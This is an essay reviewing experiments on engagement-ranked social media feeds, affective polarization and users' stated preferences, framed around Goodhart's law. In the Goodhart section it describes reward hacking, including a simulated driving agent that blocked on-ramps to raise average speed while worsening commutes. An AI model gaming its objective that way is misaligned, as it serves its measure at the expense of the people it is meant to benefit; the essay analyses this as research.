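The researchers had committed in advance to a main analysis that pools all five rankers. Together, the rankers lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The standard error of 0.012 implies a 95% interval from about −0.051 to −0.003. Only two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had significant effects on their own, and the study was too small to establish that any ranker worked better than another.

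The researchers also report that the gap between the parties on the thermometer fell by 1.5 points. They compare this with the gap's growth in the United States of about 0.6 points a year, so the fall equals about two and a half years of growth. But the thermometer result is less certain than the index result. Using the published standard error, I calculate an interval of −3.0 to 0.1.

The full index suggests a smaller change. Multiplying the effect on the index by the thermometer's standard deviation of 35 points gives 0.9 points, or about a year and a half of growth.

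The index probably fell as much because people felt less warmly toward their own party as because they felt less hostile toward the other. Feelings toward the other party warmed by 0.025 units on a standardized scale and feelings toward people's own party cooled by 0.028, though neither change was significant by itself.

The polarization estimate also reflects less than six months of use. It combines a survey just before the November election with another in January, when people had used the new rankings for three to four months. Of the 9,386 participants, 3,739 completed the January survey. Dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups, so it probably did not cause the result. The weekly questions inside the feed, which had shown the clearest effects in Piccardi's experiment, showed no significant effects here, possibly because few people answered them.

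Participants in the pooled treatment groups reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that asks, for example, whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. This change was larger than the fall in polarization, and the statistical evidence for it was stronger. It came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts challenging people's beliefs can be unpleasant. A separate experiment also suggests that a calmer feed may not feel better. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users in a group of 664, and symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

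In the researchers' main estimates, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, changes of roughly 7 to 11%. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* emphasizes the rise on X but says the team cannot explain the pattern. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. He speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief.

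Time spent on X may have risen by less than the headline figure. The pooled figures for all five rankers are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankers alone, and a simple average of the five estimates is an increase of only about 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval, which was meant to find posts that both parties would enjoy, cut time on X by half a minute.

Stafford also takes the results to suggest that the platforms' ordinary algorithms tend to polarize people. That doesn't follow, because none of the participants had a feed without engagement ranking. Adding reliable news to a feed could reduce hostility even if the feed had never increased it.

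### An engagement feed built from scratch

Researchers need to compare engagement ranking with something simpler to find out what it does. Earlier comparisons used feeds that companies had already modified. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues avoided this problem by building the engagement feed themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that they assigned 2,000 American partisans on Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

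One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and a third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly. The university's release says that this third algorithm made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so some of its effect on toxicity was built in, although Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says that it had no instructions to moderate content.

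The engagement feed showed people considerably more outrage and politics than the chronological feed, roughly 37% more before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to the university. Reading notes published under the title of Brady's paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, give separate post-election increases of 79.2% for moral outrage and 57.3% for political content. Toxic posts increased by only 13 to 17%. About 6% of all Bluesky posts were toxic, so if the chronological feed matched that average, the engagement feed contained roughly one extra toxic post in every 110.

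Only 13.6% of participants engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% produced three-quarters of that engagement. A ranker that learns from everyone's behaviour can therefore put posts that appeal mostly to a minority into the majority's feeds. The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants themselves posted, liked or shared.

The feed did change what participants believed about other people's views. After the election, participants with the engagement feed rated their network's dislike of the other party about 4.5 points higher than those with the chronological feed did. They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, which Brady had not expected. He suggests that users saw toxic posts surrounded by arguments and concluded that most people disapproved. In four earlier studies on a simulated platform, reported in *Engagement-based algorithms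 disrupt human social norm learning*, engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content.

Participants' own hostility did not clearly change. Their political sectarianism, which is closely related to affective polarization, rose slightly but not significantly, and how extreme their views on issues were did not detectably change. Brady's team planned a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations. If sectarianism varies about as much as the thermometer gap, 0.20 standard deviations is equivalent to 7 points, several times the effect Piccardi's team found by directly changing exposure to hostile posts.

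### From engagement to hostility

Combining the experiments gives a rough estimate of how engagement ranking might affect feelings toward the other party. Brady's engagement feed increased toxic posts by about 15%. In Piccardi's experiments, a 23% increase in hostile posts cooled feelings toward the other party by 2.5 points, and a 91% decrease warmed them by 2.1. If the effect is proportional to the change in exposure, a 15% increase would cool feelings by 1.6 points based on the first result (2.48 × 15 ÷ 23) or 0.3 points based on the second (2.11 × 15 ÷ 91).

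This calculation treats toxic posts on Bluesky as equivalent to posts that Piccardi's language model flagged on X, and it leaves out the much larger increase in outrage. It also assumes that effects are proportional, which Piccardi's results do not clearly support. Even so, it shows why Brady's null result is little evidence against effects of 0.3 to 1.6 points. These are about 0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations, far too small for a study designed to detect 0.20.

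Brady's experiment is good evidence that ranking purely for engagement increases outrage and, to a lesser extent, toxicity. Piccardi's is fairly good evidence that hostile posts make people colder toward the other party, at least for a day. Nobody has yet shown both effects in the same experiment, with an engagement feed making people themselves more hostile than a chronological feed does.

### The effects on one scale

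The table below converts the main results into points on the thermometer gap, using the Ranking Challenge's standard deviation of 35 points for every study that reported results in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarization. Piccardi's team measured only feelings toward the other party, so the conversion assumes that people's feelings toward their own party stayed the same.

| Study | What changed | Exposure before survey | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
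|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | 1 week | −2.1 | −4.1 to −0.2 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X | 1 week | +2.5 | +0.2 to +4.8 |
| Stray and colleagues, full index | Five rankers, three platforms | Up to 4 months | −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Stray and colleagues, thermometer only | Five rankers, three platforms | Up to 4 months | −1.5 | −3.0 to +0.1 |
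| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook | 5 weeks | −1.1 | −2.2 to just below 0 |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Instagram | 5 weeks | −1.1 | −2.2 to +0.1 |
| Allcott and colleagues | No political ads, Facebook and Instagram | 6 weeks | Not significant | Within ±1.5 |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts, Facebook | 3 months | Within ±1.1 | Within ±4.2 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on, X | 7 weeks | −0.1 | Within about ±1.4 |
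| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Not significant | – |
| Brady's team | Engagement feed instead of chronological, Bluesky | 8 weeks | Not significant | – |

The row for Gauthier's experiment uses a measure that combines affective polarization with party identification, and the row for Brady's uses sectarianism, so these two rows are less comparable with the rest.

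The studies reported as finding an effect and those reported as finding none differ much less than their headlines suggest. Leaving Facebook lowered polarization by an estimated 1.1 points, and the Ranking Challenge lowered it by 0.9. Allcott's team treated the Facebook result as null because it had corrected for testing many outcomes. The Ranking Challenge's result has a p-value of about 0.02, and the simplest correction for its eight survey outcomes would raise that to about 0.2, almost the same as the corrected figure for leaving Facebook. The Ranking Challenge chose polarization as a main outcome in advance, which makes its result more credible than one picked out afterward, but not much stronger than the earlier null result.

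On the other hand, three separate samples produced estimates close to −0.03 standard deviations. Pooling them gives about −1.0 points, with an interval from −1.6 to −0.4. This calculation assumes that all three measured the same effect, which is not quite true, and it leaves out the studies with estimates nearer zero. It is still a reason to doubt that the true effect of every such change is exactly zero.

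### Is a point or two worth caring about?

Those who think these effects matter argue that a platform could change its ranking for every user at once and leave the change in place. Brief interventions, such as a conversation with someone from the other party, reduce the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 points, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But those effects tend to fade, and it is hard to arrange conversations for a whole country.

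A small shift in the average can also move many people across a threshold. In the Ranking Challenge, the average thermometer gap was 40 points. If gaps followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35, about 7.9% of people would have a gap above 90, meaning that they love one party and hate the other. Lowering everyone's gap by 1.5 points would reduce that share to 7.3%, a difference of about 1.4 million among the 231 million adult Facebook accounts in the United States. Real thermometer scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, so this is only an illustration.

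The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also expects that a platform would get larger effects than its experiment did. Most social media use happens on phones, but the extension worked only on computers, where participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Like the Meta experiments, this one did not capture any change in what friends, politicians and journalists post. Such changes could make the true effect larger, but the experiment doesn't estimate by how much.

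Sceptics can reply that comparisons with national trends make the effects sound larger than they are. Chenyan Jia, a co-author of the experiment on X, told Scientific American that its effect was comparable to three years of historical change. But the shift was measured a day after a week-long experiment, so the comparison does not mean that three years of polarization had been undone. The effect must also level off or fade, because if every week of extra hostile posts permanently cooled people by another 2.5 points, someone who began neutral toward the other party would reach zero in 20 weeks. The Ranking Challenge's smaller estimate after months of treatment gives no sign that the effect grows.

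It is unknown whether the effect fades after a feed returns to normal. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the experiment on X, said that its effects might dissipate or compound. The Ranking Challenge could not test this because the team ran its last survey before removing the extension. Its results do suggest that the effect can continue while a new ranking remains in place, which is what matters to a platform deciding whether to adopt one.

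A change in thermometer ratings might also have few consequences beyond the survey. The Ranking Challenge found no significant change in support for partisan violence or in empathy for the other side, although general trust in other people rose slightly. The paper acknowledges that some scholars see little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic behaviour.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. Ceren Budak, the lead author, later helped to design the Ranking Challenge and write its paper. The two positions are compatible, because changing feeds could be one of the cheaper ways to reduce hostility between parties even if feeds are only a minor cause of it, or not a cause at all.

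## Is polarization a test of Goodhart's law at all?

If feeds affect hostility between parties, the experiments so far suggest a change of a point or two on a feeling thermometer. A 20-point change would be a serious harm, but not necessarily a case of Goodhart's law, which concerns a proxy and the target it stands in for. Platforms adopted engagement as a sign that people liked a post, not as a measure of political harmony. Polarization is therefore a side effect, unless someone names harmony as part of the target.

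### What makes a measure a proxy

According to *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, a proxy generally reflects "our best attempt at capturing an abstract goal" under practical limits. By this definition, a measure is a proxy for whatever its designers were trying to capture.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines proxy failure in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The paper studies software that learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A reward counts as a proxy for a goal only if the two correlate under some baseline way of behaving. Optimizing the proxy has failed if it serves the goal worse than the baseline does. Without the correlation requirement, someone could optimize the opposite of a goal and call the bad result a proxy failure.

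One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which software controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds come with shorter commutes. But the software learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Average speed rose, but commutes became far worse than with ordinary driving.

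The natural baseline for a social media feed is chronological order. Engagement is a proxy for what users value if the posts that draw more engagement in a chronological feed also tend to be the ones users value more, which is plausible. Engagement would be a proxy for political harmony only if those posts left people warmer toward the other party. There is no good reason to expect this, and the history of ragebait on X suggests the opposite.

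AI safety researchers have long distinguished the two kinds of failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, uses "reward hacking" for cases where a system games its objective, and "negative side effects" for cases where the objective ignores something in the environment that matters. A cleaning robot that scores well without cleaning properly is reward hacking. If it cleans well but breaks a vase, the broken vase is a negative side effect.

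### Three possible targets

*Building less-flawed metrics* lists confusion about the goal as a cause of bad metrics, separate from imperfect correlation. Arguments about feeds are often confused in this way, because engagement could be a proxy for at least three different goals.

If engagement is meant as a proxy for **what users value on reflection**, it has failed if ranking by it gives people a feed that they would themselves judge worse than a chronological one. Researchers can test this by asking users. Partnership on AI reports that Facebook has asked them whether particular posts were "worth your time". Polarization matters by this standard only if users mind it. Some might regret how bitter a feed has made them, while others might enjoy attacks on the other party and want more.

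If the target is **the company's long-run revenue**, engagement serves it fairly well, since a platform that nobody uses earns nothing. Engagement fails as a proxy if maximizing clicks this month drives away users or advertisers over the following years. A company could test this by giving some users a ranking that puts less weight on engagement for several years, then comparing the revenue per user in the two groups. Polarization would count as a failure only if it reduced the company's revenue, and it might increase it.

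If the goal is the public good, polarization clearly matters, but so do many other things, and failure means society is worse off overall. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook may have become slightly less hostile to the other party, but they also knew less about the news and took less part in politics. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each change matters. It is also doubtful that engagement was ever a proxy for the public good. The closest case is Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" score, because the company presented its research on such interactions as being about well-being. If that score made people more hostile, the case for Goodhart's law is stronger than it would be for a plain count of clicks, although the stated aim was people's well-being, not national harmony.

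A failure can also be mild. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A feed would fit the weak form if it had stopped getting better for its users as engagement rose. Laidlaw and colleagues would call that a failure only if the feed became worse than the baseline.

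### Four kinds of feed

If the target is what users value, then whether engagement tracks it is a separate question from whether polarization rises. Any combination of answers could easily be true of some feed.

| | Polarization rises | Polarization does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement tracks user value** | Partisan feed: a committed party supporter watches attacks on the other side, is glad to have seen them and grows more hostile | Hobby feed: an amateur carpenter watches videos about joints to the end and is glad to have learned from them |
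| **Engagement does not track user value** | Ragebait feed: a user replies furiously to taunts, wishes they would stop appearing and grows more hostile | Clickbait feed: a user opens dozens of celebrity stories, regrets the lost hour and feels the same about both parties |

An experiment that finds no effect on polarization rules out the partisan feed and the ragebait feed. It can't distinguish the hobby feed from the clickbait feed, so engagement could still diverge from what users want. A large effect on polarization would leave both the partisan feed and the ragebait feed as possibilities, and engagement diverges from what users want only in the ragebait feed.

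The two questions may still be related. If the posts that people regret are often the ones that make them hostile, evidence about polarization is also weak evidence about divergence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a feed diverges from what its users value, and expects polarization to rise in 40% of feeds that diverge and 20% of those that don't. A reliable finding that polarization had not risen would lower their estimate to 43%, and a reliable finding that it had risen would raise it to 67%. Other numbers would also change the estimate modestly, as long as the relationship between polarization and divergence was modest.

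Hostility and users' satisfaction don't always move together. The five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lowered polarization slightly, yet participants reported slightly worse experiences. Asking users what they want from a feed is therefore a much better test of divergence than measuring how they feel about political parties.

### If the target is everything people care about

Russell's view of the target is much broader. In *Human Compatible*, he calls machines beneficial if we can expect their actions to achieve "our objectives", meaning those of all eight billion people. He says social media has done damage by "optimizing the wrong objective". On this view, designers who left polarization out of the objective made the very mistake he warns about. He had described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some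 variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

This is a good reply, and one of Laidlaw and colleagues' own experiments supports it. In a simulated pandemic, software chose how strict lockdowns should be, using a reward that left out the political damage from some decisions. The reward correlated with the full goal under the baseline policy, so it counted as a proxy. Optimizing it scored −29.6 on the full goal, compared with −12.3 for the baseline. Leaving a harm out of the reward can therefore produce a proxy failure even under a strict definition, if the full goal includes that harm. By the same reasoning, engagement could be a proxy for everything people care about, and enough polarization could make the overall result worse than under a chronological feed.

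But a target this broad makes polarization a weaker test. A null result covers only one of the many things a feed might damage, and a harmful effect on polarization would have to outweigh any benefits to count as an overall failure. Someone could also add each newly discovered harm to the target afterward, so that any bad outcome would confirm the theory and no good one would count against it. Russell avoided this by naming political extremism in advance. The evidence on polarization is therefore relevant to his example, though it does little to test his general warning.

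His general warning also needs an explanation of why neglected variables would get worse. A system that ignores something might improve it, damage it or leave it unchanged. Facebook's ranked feed in 2020, for example, showed people more incivility than a chronological feed but less political content.

### A model of neglected goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation using a mathematical model. In it, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes draw on shared, limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI system's objective includes only some of them.

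They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute outside its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a neglected attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase one in its objective. That would raise its score, so it could not have settled yet.

Their worked example is a social media feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the feed's value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The feed starts out chronological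 or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being.

The table follows such a feed using invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

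At first everyone gains, because the chronological feed neglected revenue and engagement quality. But the system keeps optimizing past the best balance, and the total ends up lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern whichever two attributes they put in the objective. They also prove that the outcome can be worse than any given level if a neglected attribute can fall low enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

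Researchers treat the neglect of values as part of Goodhart's law. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes work on this problem as tying the law to AI's impact on humanity. So Russell's supporters can reasonably use the term for neglected values as well as misleading proxies.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the basic proof but argues that the more alarming result is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far neglected attributes can fall. He imagines a world where happiness and beauty matter equally, and a system that maximizes only happiness leaves 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world began with 3 units of each, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, so the system has done some good despite destroying all the beauty. The result is too strong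 because its conditions exclude any world where things can get only so bad, although proxies can obviously fail there too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition. Optimizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if the proxy neglects some attribute and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Political peace seems to meet this condition, since few people would accept the greatest possible hostility between parties in exchange for a more engaging feed. But this matters only if maximizing engagement would push hostility that far.

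### Does polarization compete with engagement?

The proof applies only if making people more hostile frees up something that the system can use to raise engagement. Posts compete for space in a feed, so a calm post can displace an infuriating one, but national harmony takes up none of that space. Replacing political arguments with gardening videos might increase engagement while reducing hostility.

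The evidence on this trade-off is mixed. Brady's engagement feed on Bluesky contained more outrage than a chronological one, which suggests that the two goals compete. But on X, Piccardi's team found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the less polarizing feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Existing recommenders are also far from perfect at maximizing engagement, so some changes may still improve both, and a conflict might appear only after the easy improvements had been made.

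Feeds also have limited control over polarization, which depends on parties, elections, television and much else. A 2017 study by Boxell and colleagues, included in Partnership on AI's reading list, found that polarization in the United States had recently grown most among the demographic groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Neth notes that a lack of control might prevent a proxy from failing, though he thinks it unwise to rely on this. In the model, a feed with little influence over hostility can reduce political harmony only within the limits of that influence, which stop short of the worst possible value. Small effects in the experiments could therefore mean that feeds have little power over political harmony, even if they use all the power they have.

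The proof also assumes that the objective never changes, but platforms often revise theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can prevent the damage if the designers keep choosing the attributes that matter most at the time and the system does not change the world too quickly. Neth objects that this requires measuring the very things that led people to use a proxy. He considers a less demanding rule, to stop optimizing when things get worse, but points out that it can be hard to tell whether they are getting worse and why. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether feeds have made polarization worse, even after years of experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

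Users' time fits the model much better than polarization does. A day has 24 hours, so every extra hour of watching has to come from sleep, work, friends or something else, and a recommender that maximizes watch time gives no weight to any of them. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook freed roughly half an hour a day, even after people moved some of their time to other social apps. To test the model on social media, researchers could ask whether people would rather spend that half hour on something else.

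## Do feeds show people what they say they want?

A few months before Twitter became X, researchers asked users about the posts in their own feeds. Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked to the newest tweets from accounts they followed. They were less keen on the political tweets it picked, which were also angrier.

### A survey of people's own tweets

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 Americans, recruited in February 2023, who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension covered the page while it saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including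 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | – | +0.24 |
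| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All of these differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 26 outcomes. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38%. The feelings in the table are reactions to single tweets, so they may not have lasted.

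The differences in what people wanted to see were small. The researchers scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1. The standard deviation on this scale cannot exceed 1, so the ranked feed's overall advantage was equivalent to at most 3 tweets in 100 changing from "no" to "yes". For political tweets, its disadvantage was equivalent to at most 9 in 100 changing from "yes" to "no". Since the ranked feed did better overall, people presumably preferred its non-political tweets to those in the chronological feed.

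Ranking had a much larger effect on use. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with ranked feeds, according to research cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Ranking therefore led people to see roughly 60% more tweets (1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.61), but it barely changed how much they wanted the tweets they saw.

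The sample may overstate how much users dislike political tweets. Efstratiou and colleagues, who used the same data, report that 76.7% of participants leaned left. A more conservative group might have objected less, since the ranked feed favoured right-leaning accounts. But the increases in partisanship and hostility appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, so the makeup of the sample does not explain them.

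Another audit from early 2023, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that the ranking favoured emotional tweets. The ranking made tweets with no likes 88% less visible.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used the survey to simulate a feed that ranks by stated preferences. For each person, they kept the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 in the survey. The simulated feed was happier than Twitter's ranked feed and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. This suggests that the extra anger in the ranked feed did not simply reflect what people would have chosen for themselves.

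The drawback is that almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after seeing the engagement feed. Twitter's ranking had shown people more from their opponents, who wrote 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one.

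A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore become an echo chamber. The simulation can't show how likely this is, because it drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by engagement ranking. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if more were available. The researchers also tried a version that favoured less hostile tweets whenever a user had rated several equally. It greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side, which suggests a platform could avoid much of the problem.

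### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024, using a standard psychological list of 19 values, including caring, tradition and societal security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

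X's algorithm favoured posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people and the protection of nature.

The team compared these patterns with each person's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with the user's own values, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values the algorithm amplified had an average correlation of −0.150 with the user's own (−0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans).

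A correlation of −0.150 is weak. One ranking accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other (0.15² = 0.0225), and even a correlation of −0.229 would mean only about 5%. The negative correlation also describes which posts the algorithm favoured among those by followed accounts, and posts by those accounts matched users' values fairly well to begin with. A feed could still match someone's values on balance even if the algorithm favoured the posts that matched them less.

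The result is more reliable for Democrats than for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

To find out why the algorithm favoured these posts, Epstein and colleagues examined what participants did in the 24 hours after installing the study's browser extension.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
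|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts reflected people's values about as well as their choice of accounts did, but replies hardly reflected them. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats' angry replies lead the algorithm to show them more posts they dislike.

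Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes beyond this evidence and does not fit the figures for likes and reposts. The article also describes an algorithm that drifts further from people's values as it gets better at predicting their behaviour. The study compared feeds during one period, so it could not test whether better prediction has that effect.

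The evidence on replies is thin. The analysis used 961 engagements by 149 people, and only about 65 of the engagements (6.8%) were replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs an experimental test. X may have come close to running one when it gave more weight to replies between friends. According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said this change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, replies were a large part of the problem, but he was describing the success of his own product.

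Epstein told 404 Media that he could not say why the gap was wider for Democrats. X might carry more right-wing posts, or Democrats might be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People often consume more of something than they would like to, and a platform that observes only their behaviour may conclude that they want even more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest hopes someone will take it away.

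In their mathematical model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self cares about how worthwhile the posts are and what else the user could be doing. It decides whether to visit the platform at all, but it can end a visit only when the impulsive self is not interested. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

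Suppose each post is worth 2 points to the reflective self while it remains interested, and the time spent on any post is worth 1 point elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*, so it wants to see an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) posts. The impulsive self carries on with probability *p*, which adds an average of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) posts after the reflective self loses interest. Each wanted post brings a net gain of 1 point, and each extra post a loss of 1 point.

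| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise the average visit from 5 posts to 9. One makes the user much better off and the other takes away most of the benefit, but a platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish them. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self stays away. This matches the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes an account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how hard its feed is to put down, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

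The harm in this model comes from treating behaviour as a record of what people want. It does not depend on greed, because the platform is trying to make its users happy. The model does not show how often real feeds resemble the third row. More engagement can also come with more benefit, as in the second row, and Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad.

Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict, because it records which posts people pick but not how much they value them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform with popular items that everyone finds fairly good and niche items that a few people love. Recommending only popular items maximizes engagement, but the platform never learns who would love the niche ones. In one version of the model, trying both kinds of item lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises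 users' benefit by 53%. These figures depend on invented preferences, but they show that a small loss of engagement could in principle bring users a large gain.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

An experiment with news articles found a similar conflict in practice. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 articles. They trained models to predict both answers from how people responded to other articles. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants either a random recommendation or one based on the predicted "actual" or "ideal" answers.

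The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. For example, the "actual" model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, while the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
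| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Compared with the "actual" recommendations, choosing articles by what people would ideally read lowered engagement by 12 percentage points. People enjoyed the articles less, but they felt better off and said they would pay about 19% more for the service. Both kinds of personalized recommendation outperformed random ones on every measure, so even the "actual" recommendations gave people something they valued.

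The two kinds of preference also overlap considerably. If the three groups were about equal in size, the two models agreed on the best article for roughly four in ten people. The experiment also differed greatly from a real feed, because each person received only one recommendation and had to read it, even if they would otherwise have skipped it. The results do not show whether people would keep using a feed full of personal finance tips.

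### What platforms have learned by asking

Platforms have run larger tests on real feeds but have published few of them. Cunningham and colleagues collected findings from a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms, and from leaked Facebook documents.

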